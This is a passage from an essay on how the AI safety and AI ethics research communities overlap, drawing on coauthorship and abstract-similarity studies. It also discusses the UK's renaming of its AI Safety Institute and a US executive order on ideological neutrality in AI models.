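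Both numbers are probably too high. Coauthors share a paper, so their scores tend to agree, which raises the 83.1% even if people choose collaborators without regard to field. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", and one stray match makes an author mixed, which raises the 51.0%.

The study's figures on coauthorship distance also suggest a weaker divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

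Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,550 papers into ethics and safety by source, counting everything from the FAccT and AIES conferences as ethics. The safety papers, which run up to July 2025, came from an earlier collection, 35 labs and a number of individual researchers. They then used software to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts. They found that safety abstracts grew more similar to the average ethics abstract over the years, but they caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

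One author also read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories. The most striking overlap in methods between the two communities was learning human values and preferences. But conflicts between different groups' values appeared almost only in ethics papers, and participatory methods were almost entirely absent from safety papers. These results don't contradict the first, because the general language of two fields can converge while a particular topic stays in one of them.

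Sorting by venue may still hide some adoption. Anthropic's paper on its public constitution appeared at FAccT, so it could count as ethics even though Anthropic researchers helped write it. Most of the researchers who wrote the pluralism roadmap worked at universities outside the listed labs. A paper on value conflict could also lose that label if three other categories fitted better. So "almost absent" is probably an exaggeration for alignment research as a whole, especially after the newer methods of 2026. Neither study tracks citations between the two communities, so neither can show how much alignment researchers borrowed.

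### Governments that moved the other way

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had argued that the definition of AI safety affects which work gets money and official attention, and the government deliberately narrowed that definition. Fairness researchers had feared that talk of human extinction would distract from their concerns. The change only partly fits that fear, because the government's stated reason was national security.

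In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

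One of its complaints is that a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures. The model was Google's Gemini, which did this in early 2024 because the company had tuned it to show a wide range of people. This attempt to fix a representational harm had reached a product, but it failed because the correction applied even when the user had asked for a particular group or period.

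The order does raise the question that fairness researchers raised earlier. It assumes that developers' choices put values into a model and that the people who use it should not have to accept those values. Conservatives have a reasonable basis for the complaint, since research found that OpenAI's tuned models matched conservative opinion less closely than liberal opinion. The order also lets companies show compliance by disclosing information such as their instructions to the model, which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted.

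Fairness researchers generally want the people a system affects to have a say in it, and many doubt that any default is neutral. The order instead treats neutrality as achievable and leaves the government, as the customer, to judge it. It also covers only values a developer encodes intentionally. Much of the evidence points to values nobody chose, such as the stances a model picks up from instruction-following data, so a developer could comply with the order and still sell a model with a political lean.

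Neutrality is also harder to judge than the order suggests. Many people would call Answer B neutral because it leaves the care-home decision to the family. Someone who believes that children owe their parents care at home would say B is not neutral, because it treats a care home as an acceptable choice.
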